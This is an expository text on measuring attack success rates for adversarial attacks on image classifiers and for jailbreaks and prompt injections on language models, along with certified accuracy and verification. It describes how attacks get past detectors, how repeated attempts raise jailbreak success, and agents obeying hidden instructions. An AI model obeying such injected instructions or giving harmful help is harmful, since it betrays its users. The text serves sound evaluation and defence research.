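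A paper's formula for ASR doesn't always show which of these rates it reports. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) define ASR as the share of all images that are successfully perturbed. Their CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 87%, so attacks could turn at most 87% of all images from right to wrong, yet the reported ASR for AutoAttack is 100%. They must have either counted the model's initial errors as successes or attacked only images that it classified correctly.

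Ouyang and colleagues seem to have used two denominators for attack success rate (ASR) in the same paper, which tested how well ChatGPT labelled reviews as positive, negative or neutral. When they replaced words in film reviews with synonyms, accuracy fell from 80.65% to 38.71%, and they report an ASR of 52%. This equals the 41.94-point drop divided by the initial accuracy, so it counts only the reviews ChatGPT first labelled correctly. When they added typing errors to the same reviews, accuracy fell by 19.36 points and the reported ASR is 19.35%, which fits a denominator of all reviews.

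| What counts as a success | Out of | Who uses it | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before, wrong after | Inputs right before | Dong and colleagues (untargeted); Zimmerli and colleagues; *SoundBreak*; *SAIPAS* | 300 / 900 | 33.3% |
| Right before, wrong after | All inputs | Ouyang and colleagues (stated formula) | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Answer changed | All inputs | Djilani and colleagues | 360 / 1,000 | 36% |
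| Wrong before or after | All inputs | Lorenz and colleagues (one reading) | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |

Papers also use different denominators for targeted attacks. Dong and colleagues divide targeted successes by all inputs but untargeted successes by the correctly classified inputs, so their two rates aren't directly comparable. Because their targets are random wrong classes, a model's initial error will sometimes match the target by chance. With ten classes, about 11 of our 100 initial errors would match, so an attack that did nothing would score 1.1%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this by excluding any input that belongs to the target class or that the model already assigns to it.

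When an attack produces several altered versions of each input, the evaluator must also decide whether to count inputs or versions. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for decision models that work with text and images, reports both. If the attack makes four versions of each of the 900 correctly classified inputs, and 450 of the 3,600 versions succeed, spread over 300 inputs, the sample-level rate is 300/900, or 33.3%, and the candidate-level rate is 450/3,600, or 12.5%. Adding versions can lower the candidate-level rate, while the sample-level rate can only rise or stay the same.

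Averaging causes a similar problem. *SAIPAS* calculates a rate for each class and then averages the rates. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 90 correctly classified images in one class and 1 of 10 in another, the average rate is 30%, but the attack has succeeded on 46% of the correctly classified images.

### Converting between success rate and accuracy

Let N be the number of inputs, c the number that the model classifies correctly before the attack, and b the number of those that the attack breaks. Clean accuracy is c/N, ASR is b/c, and c − b inputs survive. So:

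adversarial accuracy = (c − b)/N = (c/N) × (1 − b/c) = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

In the example, 90% × (1 − 33.3%) = 60%. This formula holds only when the denominator of the ASR is c. With the 30% figure, it would wrongly give 63%. That figure should instead be subtracted from c, which gives 90% − 30% = 60%. The 40% figure is subtracted from 100%, which also gives 60%. The 36% figure can't be converted exactly without knowing how many of the changed answers were originally correct.

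Rearranging the formula gives ASR = 1 − adversarial accuracy / clean accuracy. Adversarial accuracy must exclude inputs that the model misclassified before the attack but classified correctly after it. Using the 61% that includes them gives an ASR of 32.2% instead of 33.3%.

Zimmerli and colleagues measured this bias. Some of their tests included only altered images, so they estimated ASR from the relative drop in accuracy, using a similar set of unaltered images for comparison. They checked the method on 36 models and 19 attacks for which they had both versions of the images. The estimate was too low by 3.09 percentage points on average, which they attribute to repaired errors, but it still ranked the models consistently.

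People often use a shorter conversion, ASR = 1 − adversarial accuracy. Djilani and colleagues note that it holds for a model with 100% test accuracy. It also holds if the evaluator discards every misclassified input before starting, since clean accuracy on the remaining inputs is then 100%. In other cases it overstates the ASR of correct inputs by

(1 − clean accuracy) × (1 − ASR)

For our model, the error is 10% × 66.7%, or 6.7 points, which is the gap between 33.3% and 40%. At a clean accuracy of 99%, the error is never more than one point. On ImageNet, many of the models that Su and colleagues tested have clean accuracies between 70% and 80%, so the error can exceed 20 points.

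### When the two metrics disagree

Because adversarial accuracy includes clean accuracy and ASR doesn't, the two can put models in opposite orders. Model A has a clean accuracy of 95% and an ASR of 40%. Model B has 70% and 25%. On 1,000 inputs:

| Model | Right before | Broken | Right before and after | ASR | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 380 | 570 | 40% | 57% |
| B | 700 | 175 | 525 | 25% | 52.5% |

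A has higher adversarial accuracy than B, even though its ASR is also higher. A's ASR would have to rise above 44.7% before its adversarial accuracy fell below B's.

Adversarial accuracy is useful to someone deploying a model because it measures how often the model will be right on inputs under attack. A is right more often than B both with and without an attack, so a user choosing between them should prefer A. ASR is useful to a researcher because it measures the share of correct answers that an attack turns wrong. It is a better guide to whether a defence works because, as Djilani and colleagues explained, adversarial accuracy also rises with ordinary accuracy. If a model's clean accuracy rises from 70% to 95% and its ASR stays at 40%, its adversarial accuracy rises from 42% to 57%.

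ASR has its own weakness when comparing models, because each model has a different set of correctly classified inputs. Suppose A correctly classifies all 700 images that B does, plus 250 harder ones. Attacks succeed on 175 of the shared 700 for each model, and on 205 of A's additional 250. The models are equally robust on the images they share, and A's ASR is higher only because it includes images that B never classified correctly. Su and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their analysis on the 327 images that all 18 of their models classified correctly, and their conclusions stayed the same.

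Reporting adversarial accuracy alongside clean accuracy is a safer way to summarize a model's performance than reporting ASR alone, because a model that outputs "cat" for every picture gets a perfect ASR of 0%. For attacks on a single model, both metrics give the same ranking, since clean accuracy is fixed and a higher ASR always means lower adversarial accuracy.

### Successes that a detector misses

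Some systems put a detector in front of the classifier to reject suspicious inputs. An attack on such a system has to fool the classifier and also get past the detector. Lorenz and colleagues measure this with the attack success rate under detection (ASRD):

ASRD = ASR × (share of successful alterations that the detector misses)

If a detector catches 240 of the 300 successful alterations in our example, it misses 20% of them, and the attack success rate falls from 33.3% to 6.7%. The miss rate used in this calculation must cover successful alterations only. A detector might miss 10% of all altered images but 20% of those that fool the classifier, and multiplying 33.3% by 10% would give 3.3%, half the correct rate.

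This measure can reverse the ranking of attacks. Lorenz and colleagues used a detector that identifies attacks from traces in an image's spatial frequencies. On their undefended CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack and two attacks that search for small alterations, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, all had an ASR of 100%. With one version of the detector, the rates fell to 0% for AutoAttack, 53.3% for DeepFool and 42.7% for Carlini–Wagner. They conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that it is a poor guide to practical risk.

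Their results show that ASR alone overstates the threat from conspicuous attacks. But an attacker can still use DeepFool and get through about half the time, so the results don't show that the detector makes the system safe. The results also depend on how many clean images the detector rejects. If half the test images were clean, the published detection scores imply that this version flagged about 8% of clean images in the AutoAttack test and 42% in the DeepFool test. It flagged only 47% of the altered images in the DeepFool test, so it was barely better than guessing there.

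A detector typically gives each input a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and rejects more clean inputs, as in this invented case:

| Clean inputs flagged | Successful alterations missed | ASR under detection (out of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (detector off) | 300 | 33.3% |
| 1% | 120 | 13.3% |
| 10% | 30 | 3.3% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

A detector that rejects every input has an attack success rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the share of clean inputs flagged. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) limit that share in advance by scoring a set of clean images and setting the threshold at a chosen rank. With 999 clean images and a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. A new clean image from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of scoring above the threshold and being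 flagged. Images from a different camera might be flagged more often.

Lorenz and colleagues tested standard attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An adaptive attacker can add the detector's score to the loss and search for an alteration that fools the classifier and keeps that score below the detection threshold. Su and colleagues note that the Carlini–Wagner attack had bypassed ten detection methods by 2018. An attack success rate measured with a detector in place is therefore convincing only if the attacker knew about the detector and tried to beat it.

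### What a reported rate must state

Suppose a paper reports only an ASR of 30% and a clean accuracy of 90%. Adversarial accuracy is 63% if the ASR covers only the initially correct inputs, 60% if it is the share of all inputs that the attack broke, and 70% if it is the share of all inputs that were wrong before or after the attack. To remove the ambiguity, the paper should report how many inputs the evaluator tested, how many the model got right before the attack, and how many of those the attack broke. These should be counts of inputs, not of their altered versions, and the paper should say which cases it left out. *DecisionRobust*, for instance, excludes attacks that produced no valid response. If that removed 50 unbroken inputs from our 900, the ASR would rise from 33.3% to 35.3%.

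A paper must also state the attacker's goal. If the attack was targeted, its failures include any inputs that the model assigned to a wrong class other than the target, so converting the success rate to accuracy gives only an upper limit on accuracy under that attack.

The success rate depends just as much on the budget. Without a limit on the size of the alteration, attacks that search for the smallest successful one often reach nearly 100% on every model, so Su and colleagues compared models by the size of the alterations instead. Dong and colleagues make such attacks comparable with fixed-budget ones by counting any alteration larger than the budget as a failure. Cinà and colleagues complain that some papers report success at a fixed budget and others the median size of the alteration, which makes attacks hard to compare.

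Like adversarial accuracy, even a fully specified ASR depends on the strength of the attack. Because 100 inputs in the running example are undecided, the true share of correct inputs that an attacker could break lies between 33.3% and 44.4%. An ASR cannot be converted into certified accuracy. It gives only an upper bound, which is 60% in this example.

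## Attack success rate for language models

Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, such as one for help with a phishing website. A prompt injection hides an instruction in something the model reads during a task, such as an email a user wants it to summarize, and succeeds if the model follows that instruction. Evaluators report an attack success rate (ASR) for both, but the rate is harder to define for text than for image labels.

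Unlike an image, which has one correct label, a request to a language model has many acceptable and unacceptable responses, so a person or program, known as the judge, has to decide whether each response counts as a success for the attacker. Evaluators also have no agreed perturbation set, because an attacker can reword a request completely, translate it or surround it with pages of other text, and no norm limits such changes. They mostly limit the number of attempts instead. The output is also usually random, because the model draws each word from a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The model may refuse a request the first time and answer it the second, so each request has a probability of success rather than a fixed result.

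Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two such rates can show that one system is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. They treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the rate for all patients with the disease. A comparison then has to meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one isn't coherent, however many patients take part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR measures its own probability accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published jailbreak comparisons fail one of these conditions.

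### What the rate counts

The name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, most jailbreak studies instead count the share of requests for which the attacker reached the goal, and they differ in how many tries the attacker gets. The main versions are:

- single-attempt rate: the share of requests for which one response succeeds
- success within k attempts: the share of requests for which at least one of k responses succeeds
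- best single method: the highest rate that any one attack method reaches over all requests
- best method per request: the share of requests for which at least one of several methods succeeds

Suppose an evaluator tries two attack methods on 100 requests and collects one response per method for each request. The first method succeeds on 40 requests and the second on 30, with 10 requests in both groups.

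| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Successful responses | (40 + 30) / 200 | 35% |
| Requests, best single method | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Requests, best method for each | (40 + 30 − 10) / 100 | 60% |

The 60% corresponds to AutoAttack's worst case for each image. Published labels don't reliably distinguish it from the 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one study uses "Top-1" for the best method per request and another uses it for the best single method. Choosing the best single method on the same requests used to score it also inflates the rate. A fairer test runs the chosen method on new requests.

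### How repeated attempts change the rate

Let pᵢ be the probability that one attempt succeeds on request i. If attempts are independent, then

success within k attempts = average over all requests of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Two systems with the same single-attempt success rate of 10% can have very different rates after repeated attempts. In system A, every attempt at every request has a 10% chance of success, so the rate after 50 independent attempts per request is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. In system B, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate after 50 attempts is still 10%. If attempts are independent, any other system with a 10% single-attempt rate falls between these two.

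Real systems seem to lie in the middle. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had been equally vulnerable, the formula would give 38.2% for ten attempts and 99.2% for 100. The measured rate is close to the formula's at ten attempts but far below it at 100, probably because attacks succeed early on the easy cases and the remaining cases are harder. For the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If every case had been equally vulnerable, the rate by the 200th attempt would have been almost exactly 100%.

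An attack's success rate over many attempts can't be compared with another attack's success rate on a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found this error in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an older attack. The new attack sampled 392 responses to each request and passed the most promising one to the judge, while the older attack sampled one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

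To find out how much of the gain came from the extra attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests. They sampled 49 responses per request under each of 49 combinations of temperature and similar settings. The single-attempt rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but success within 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others moved from almost no chance to a small one, so the models became more like system A and less like system B.

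Repeating an unaltered request can succeed nearly as often as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request but giving the baseline of unaltered requests only one. On one Llama 2 model, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time and the best jailbreak 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests to this model 50 times each at a high temperature and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. A study that allows an attack 50 attempts should allow the baseline 50 as well.

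How an attack's attempts are organized can also determine which attack has the higher success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests from the public AdvBench collection. On one of the models, Vicuna-7B, the DeepInception attack got one response per request and succeeded on 32%. Another attack, rewriting, ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When DeepInception got five responses per request and rewriting got a single search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

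The result doesn't show that DeepInception is the better attack, because rewriting lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its attempts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Rewriting also makes additional calls to the model to revise its requests, so equal numbers of responses don't mean equal effort. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success at several budgets, which would give a curve much like the robustness curves for image classifiers.

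### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss real successes and can count failures as successes. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false positive rate is the share of failures that it counts as successes. For single attempts:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Suppose two systems each give 1,000 responses, of which 200 are real successes for the attacker. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it recognizes 180 of each system's 200 successes. It also wrongly counts 40 of the first system's 800 failures (5%) as successes, and 160 of the second's (20%). The observed rates are 22% and 34%, although both systems have a true rate of 20%.

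If the error rates are known, the formula can be reversed:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

This gives 17/85 for the first system and 14/70 for the second, both 20%. To apply it, the evaluator needs the judge's error rates on each system, so people have to label a sample of each system's responses. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that jailbreak studies rarely report how well the judge performs on each system.

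A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison between them. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. Those numbers imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. The judge's error rate is the same on both systems, but its errors are mostly missed successes on the first and mostly false positives on the second.

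False positives matter most for well-defended systems. If the true attack success rate is 1%, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% give an observed rate of 5.85%, and about five in six reported successes are false positives.

Published results suggest that judges' error rates differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used two automatic judges on the same attack. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge that used ChatGPT reversed the order, giving 64% and 36%. The same study found that an older Claude model had a distinctive way of responding safely that both judges often misclassified as compliance. Errors can also depend on the attack, because some attacks confuse a model into producing nonsense, which common judges sometimes count as a success.

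Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges across all their attacks. Keyword matching counts a response as successful if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. A classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of responses, gives a risk score and counts anything above 0.5. The third judge is a language model, Qwen3-30B, following the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring method. It decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores

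(specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

which ranges from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as a success. The rates below cover 50 requests on each of the three models:

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
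| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Of the eight attacks, translation has the highest success rate under keyword matching and the classifier, and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a success. The classifier counted more successes than the Qwen3 judge for translation but far fewer for DeepInception, so the judges can't be ranked from lenient to strict.

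Disagreement between judges doesn't alone show which one is wrong. Keyword matching tests whether the model refused, while StrongREJECT tests whether it gave useful help, and a model can fail to give useful help without refusing. To check a judge for errors, researchers need a definition of success and responses that people have labelled by that definition. Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate the Qwen3 judge in this way, and the same model also helped to construct two of the attacks.

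Judge errors inflate ASR more when each attack is repeated, because the judge has more chances to count a failure as a success. If a judge has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, a system that never gives a harmful response would have an expected ASR of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%, after 50 attempts per attack.

This makes the study's most alarming result hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, at the software's default temperature, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. An informal manual check put the rate at about 42%, close to the Qwen3 figure.

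Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful responses rare without ruling them out, so one refusal is weak evidence of safety. The manual check supports this, but one person did it without written criteria, and it's unclear how much of the rise comes from incoherent responses that the judge counts as successes. The study also covers only three small models, and the experimenters didn't repeat the full runs to see how much the rates vary. The evidence that the choice of judge and the number of attempts can change a ranking is stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking.

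### Requests that are not harmful

Even a perfect judge can't produce a valid rate if the test requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. The models they tested complied with 31% to 52% of these requests without any jailbreak, and with up to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocuous, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps and a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence.

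They checked whether answering each of the ten requests about political activities would have broken the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. One answer clearly would have, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Several requests asked only whether the model could do something, such as write campaign material, without giving the details it would need. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR of more than 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as though the models had often broken the policy.

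Including harmless requests in a test set also makes improvements look smaller. Suppose 20 of 100 test requests are harmless and the model rightly answers all of them, while attacks succeed on 8 of the other 80. If the harmless answers are counted as successes, the reported ASR is 28%, although the rate on harmful requests is 10%. If a new defence halves the real successes to 4, the reported rate falls only to 24%.

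A higher ASR for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult content requests were milder. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if the requests in both categories reflect what people ask a deployed system. The comparison then shows how often each kind of failure happens in use, but not that the system is inherently more vulnerable to one of them.

This criticism applies when someone turns the results of attacks into percentages and compares them. It doesn't apply to attacking models without measuring anything, because one harmful response proves that a weakness exists, whatever the sampling method.

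### What one system card counts

AI companies publish ASRs in system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran on a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives two ASRs for each of several prompt-injection tests. In the coding test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 attempts in all. The attempt-level rate is the share of those 8,000 that succeeded. The scenario-level rate is the share of the 40 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Some results include probes, an additional safeguard that checks what the model's tools return before the model acts on it. All the models in the table, which are Anthropic's own, used extended reasoning:

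| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Sonnet 5 with probes | 0.09% | 5 of 40 (12.5%) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Mythos 5 with probes | 0.41% | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

Over the same 8,000 attempts, Opus 5 has an ASR of 0.56% measured per attempt and 32.5% measured per scenario. About 45 attempts succeeded, and they fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same 0.56% chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one, so the successes were concentrated in the scenarios where the model was more vulnerable.

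The two rates don't always give the same ranking. With probes, Sonnet 5 has half the attempt-level rate of Opus 5, but attacks succeeded against it in one more scenario. For Mythos 5, adding probes slightly reduced the attempt-level rate, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. Differences of one to three scenarios may be due to chance.

The relevant rate depends on the attacker. Anthropic describes the test as deliberately generous, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection with each attempt. The scenario-level rate is the relevant one for an attacker who persists against one target anyway. But Anthropic also warns in the card that one hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 0.56% chance of obeying, about 56 will obey, even though each faced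 only one attempt.

In the coding test, Anthropic tested the new models with an attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

Scenario-level rates from different tests in the card aren't comparable if the number of attempts differs. In the browser test, the attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, with at least one success in 11 environments, or 8.5%. That scenario-level rate is lower than the 32.5% for coding, but the coding attacker had 20 times as many attempts per scenario. Per attempt, the browser attacks succeeded more often than the coding attacks, which had a rate of 0.56%. Judge error is probably a smaller concern in the browser test than with jailbreaks, because a program inside each environment checks whether the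 model carried out the hidden instruction.

A further test compares models from different companies using 1,130 attacks from a public competition. An attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the chances are 3.1% and 20.0%. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models ran as publicly available services that may have included some. This difference would, if anything, have made the Claude models look worse. Anthropic warns against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro directly, because participants in the competition developed the attacks by testing them on that model.

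### Wrongly refused requests and task success

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0%, so evaluators also need to measure useful behaviour. For jailbreaks, they measure the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

The Opus 5 card reports how often the model gave harmful help and how often it refused harmless requests. When users reached the model directly, without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, it gave harmful help in response to 3.66% of harmful requests and refused 0.09% of harmless ones. With those instructions, the figures were 1.46% and 0.47%. The instructions prevented more than half of the harmful responses but led the model to refuse about four more of every thousand harmless requests.

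In a separate test of coding agents, Sonnet 5 looked safer than Opus 5 by refusal rate alone, refusing 92.37% of malicious requests compared with 89.00%. But it successfully handled only 91.55% of permitted requests, many of them legitimate security work, while Opus 5 handled 99.82%.

For prompt injection, the matching measure is task success under attack, the share of tasks that an agent completes for its user when the material it reads contains a hidden instruction. An agent can complete the task and obey the attacker as well, so this share and the ASR don't have to add up to 100%. In an invented example, two agents each attempt 100 tasks that contain an injection:

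| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task, ignores the injection | 50 | 85 |
| Completes the task, obeys the injection | 0 | 4 |
| Fails the task, obeys the injection | 0 | 2 |
| Fails the task, ignores the injection | 50 | 9 |
| **ASR** | **0%** | **6%** |
| **Task success under attack** | **50%** | **89%** |

The first row is the closest equivalent of adversarial accuracy because it counts the cases in which the agent did what it should and the attack failed. Agent B does better on this measure, but a user whose agent can transfer money may still prefer Agent A.

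The evaluator should also run the same tasks without injections. If agent A still completes only 50, it is simply a weaker agent. If it completes 90, the injections stopped it from finishing at least 40 tasks, and an attacker who only wanted to disrupt its work has succeeded despite an ASR of 0%.

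## Certified accuracy from formal verification

Certified accuracy, the lower bound on true robust accuracy, counts only the inputs for which a verifier has a proof. For a correct class y and a rival class j, the margin at a point x′ is f_y(x′) − f_j(x′). The verifier computes a lower bound L_j(x), a number that this margin never falls below anywhere in the perturbation set S(x). Then:

certified accuracy = (number of i with F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and L_j(xᵢ) > 0 for every class j other than yᵢ) / N

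The verifier has to prove separately for each incorrect class that the correct class scores higher. If it proves that "cat" always outscores "dog" but can't rule out "frog" outscoring "cat", the photograph doesn't count toward certified accuracy.

The condition F(xᵢ) = yᵢ matters when a verifier proves only that the model's answer stays the same, as in the local robustness of Katz and colleagues. It is redundant when the verifier proves a positive margin across the perturbation set, because that set includes the unaltered image, and a positive margin there makes the answer correct. In the running example, suppose the verifier also proves that the answer can't change for 30 of the 100 inputs the model initially gets wrong. The share of inputs with a proved constant prediction is then 530/1,000, or 53%, while certified accuracy is still 50%.

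### Proved, refuted or undecided

For each input, a verifier returns one of three results. "Proved" means all the lower bounds are positive. "Refuted" means the verifier found a point in the perturbation set that the model gets wrong. "Undecided" means the verifier established neither, because its method was too crude or it ran out of time.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every input it reports as robust is robust, and complete if it reports every robust input as robust. Neither property is very useful alone. A program that always answers "undecided" is sound. An attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete, because robust inputs have none to find, but it isn't sound. In practice, researchers use "complete verifier" for a program that is also meant to be sound and that decides every input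 given enough time.

Incomplete verifiers save time by computing only a lower bound on the smallest margin, and this bound may be well below the true value. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works out a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer. If the smallest margin in the perturbation set is 0.2, a bound of 0.1 proves robustness, but a bound of −0.3 leaves the input undecided. A negative bound doesn't show that an attack exists, because the smallest margin may still be positive.

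A complete verifier finds the sign of the smallest margin. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that it usually does so by branch and bound. This method divides the problem into smaller cases and applies bounds that take little compute to each.

### Splitting one neuron

An invented model with a single input value z shows how a split helps. The attacker can move z anywhere from −1 to 1, and the margin is

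0.8 + 0.5z − ReLU(z)

The crudest method bounds each term separately. The term 0.5z is at least −0.5, and ReLU(z) is at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.8 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.7. Because this bound is negative, it can't show whether the input is robust. The bound is too low because it uses z = −1 in one term and z = 1 in the other, and z can't have both values at once.

The verifier now splits the ReLU into its two linear cases:

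- For z from −1 to 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and the margin is 0.8 + 0.5z. Its smallest value, at z = −1, is 0.3.
- For z from 0 to 1, the ReLU outputs z and the margin is 0.8 − 0.5z. Its smallest value, at z = 1, is also 0.3.

The two cases cover every allowed z, and the margin is positive in both, so the model is robust on this input. If the constant were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the margin at z = 1 would be −0.1. That point would be an adversarial example, so the verifier would refute the claim that the model is robust on this input.

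In a larger network, many other ReLUs remain after the first split. The verifier computes a bound for each half, sets aside any half with a positive bound, and splits another neuron in each remaining half. It can skip neurons whose input stays on one side of zero throughout the perturbation set.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies on or below the line (z + 1)/2. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives a margin of at least 0.8 + 0.5z − 0.5z − 0.5 = 0.3, which verifies the example without any split. In a deep network, the errors from many such lines add up, so the best verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. One of them, α,β-CROWN, tightens its bounds by adjusting the slopes of the lines with gradient steps, and runs mostly on a graphics processor.

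### How the time limit changes the score

Because a verifier may run for hours on a single input, evaluators stop it after a fixed time. Suppose the verifier in the running example proves 500 of the 1,000 inputs robust with a limit of 100 seconds per input. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, it also proves 60 of the 100 undecided inputs robust. Certified accuracy rises from 50% to 56%, although the model hasn't changed. Reported certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the model.

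*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a comparison of methods for training verifiable networks, counts an input towards certified accuracy if there exists a sound verifier that certifies it. Read literally, that would make certified accuracy equal to true robust accuracy, since complete verifiers exist for ReLU networks. But the study reports the share of inputs that one particular verifier could certify within a time limit, and the definition obscures this dependence on the verifier and the limit.

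The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is greatest for networks that developers trained against attacks without trying to make them verifiable. For one such CIFAR-10 network at an L∞ budget of 2/255, Mao and colleagues report an adversarial accuracy of 72.41% and a certified accuracy of about 0, because the verifier certified none of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. Running all 10,000 test images to that limit would take up to 116 days on one machine. Even if the ten images were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a certified accuracy as high as 26%. De Palma says that verifiers generally fail to verify such networks in a reasonable time, so a certified accuracy near zero is poor evidence that the network is vulnerable to attack.

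Time limits also matter for networks trained to be verifiable. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for two such networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Both come from α,β-CROWN with 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. Adding the images on which time ran out to the certified ones gives the highest possible value of the true robust accuracy:

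| Network | Certified accuracy | Time ran out | Possible true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher than the wide network's, but the ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust. The table does show that the wide network's robustness is harder to prove.

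Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool that supplied some of the competition's test problems, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons need splitting. With a fixed time limit, the rewritten network could get a lower certified accuracy than the original, even though every attack would affect both equally.

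Longer time limits don't always change a comparison. Kaulen and colleagues studied methods for training verifiable networks, which trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. For each method, they looked for the networks that no other network beat on both measures. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 didn't change the final sets of these networks. At 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to get the same result.

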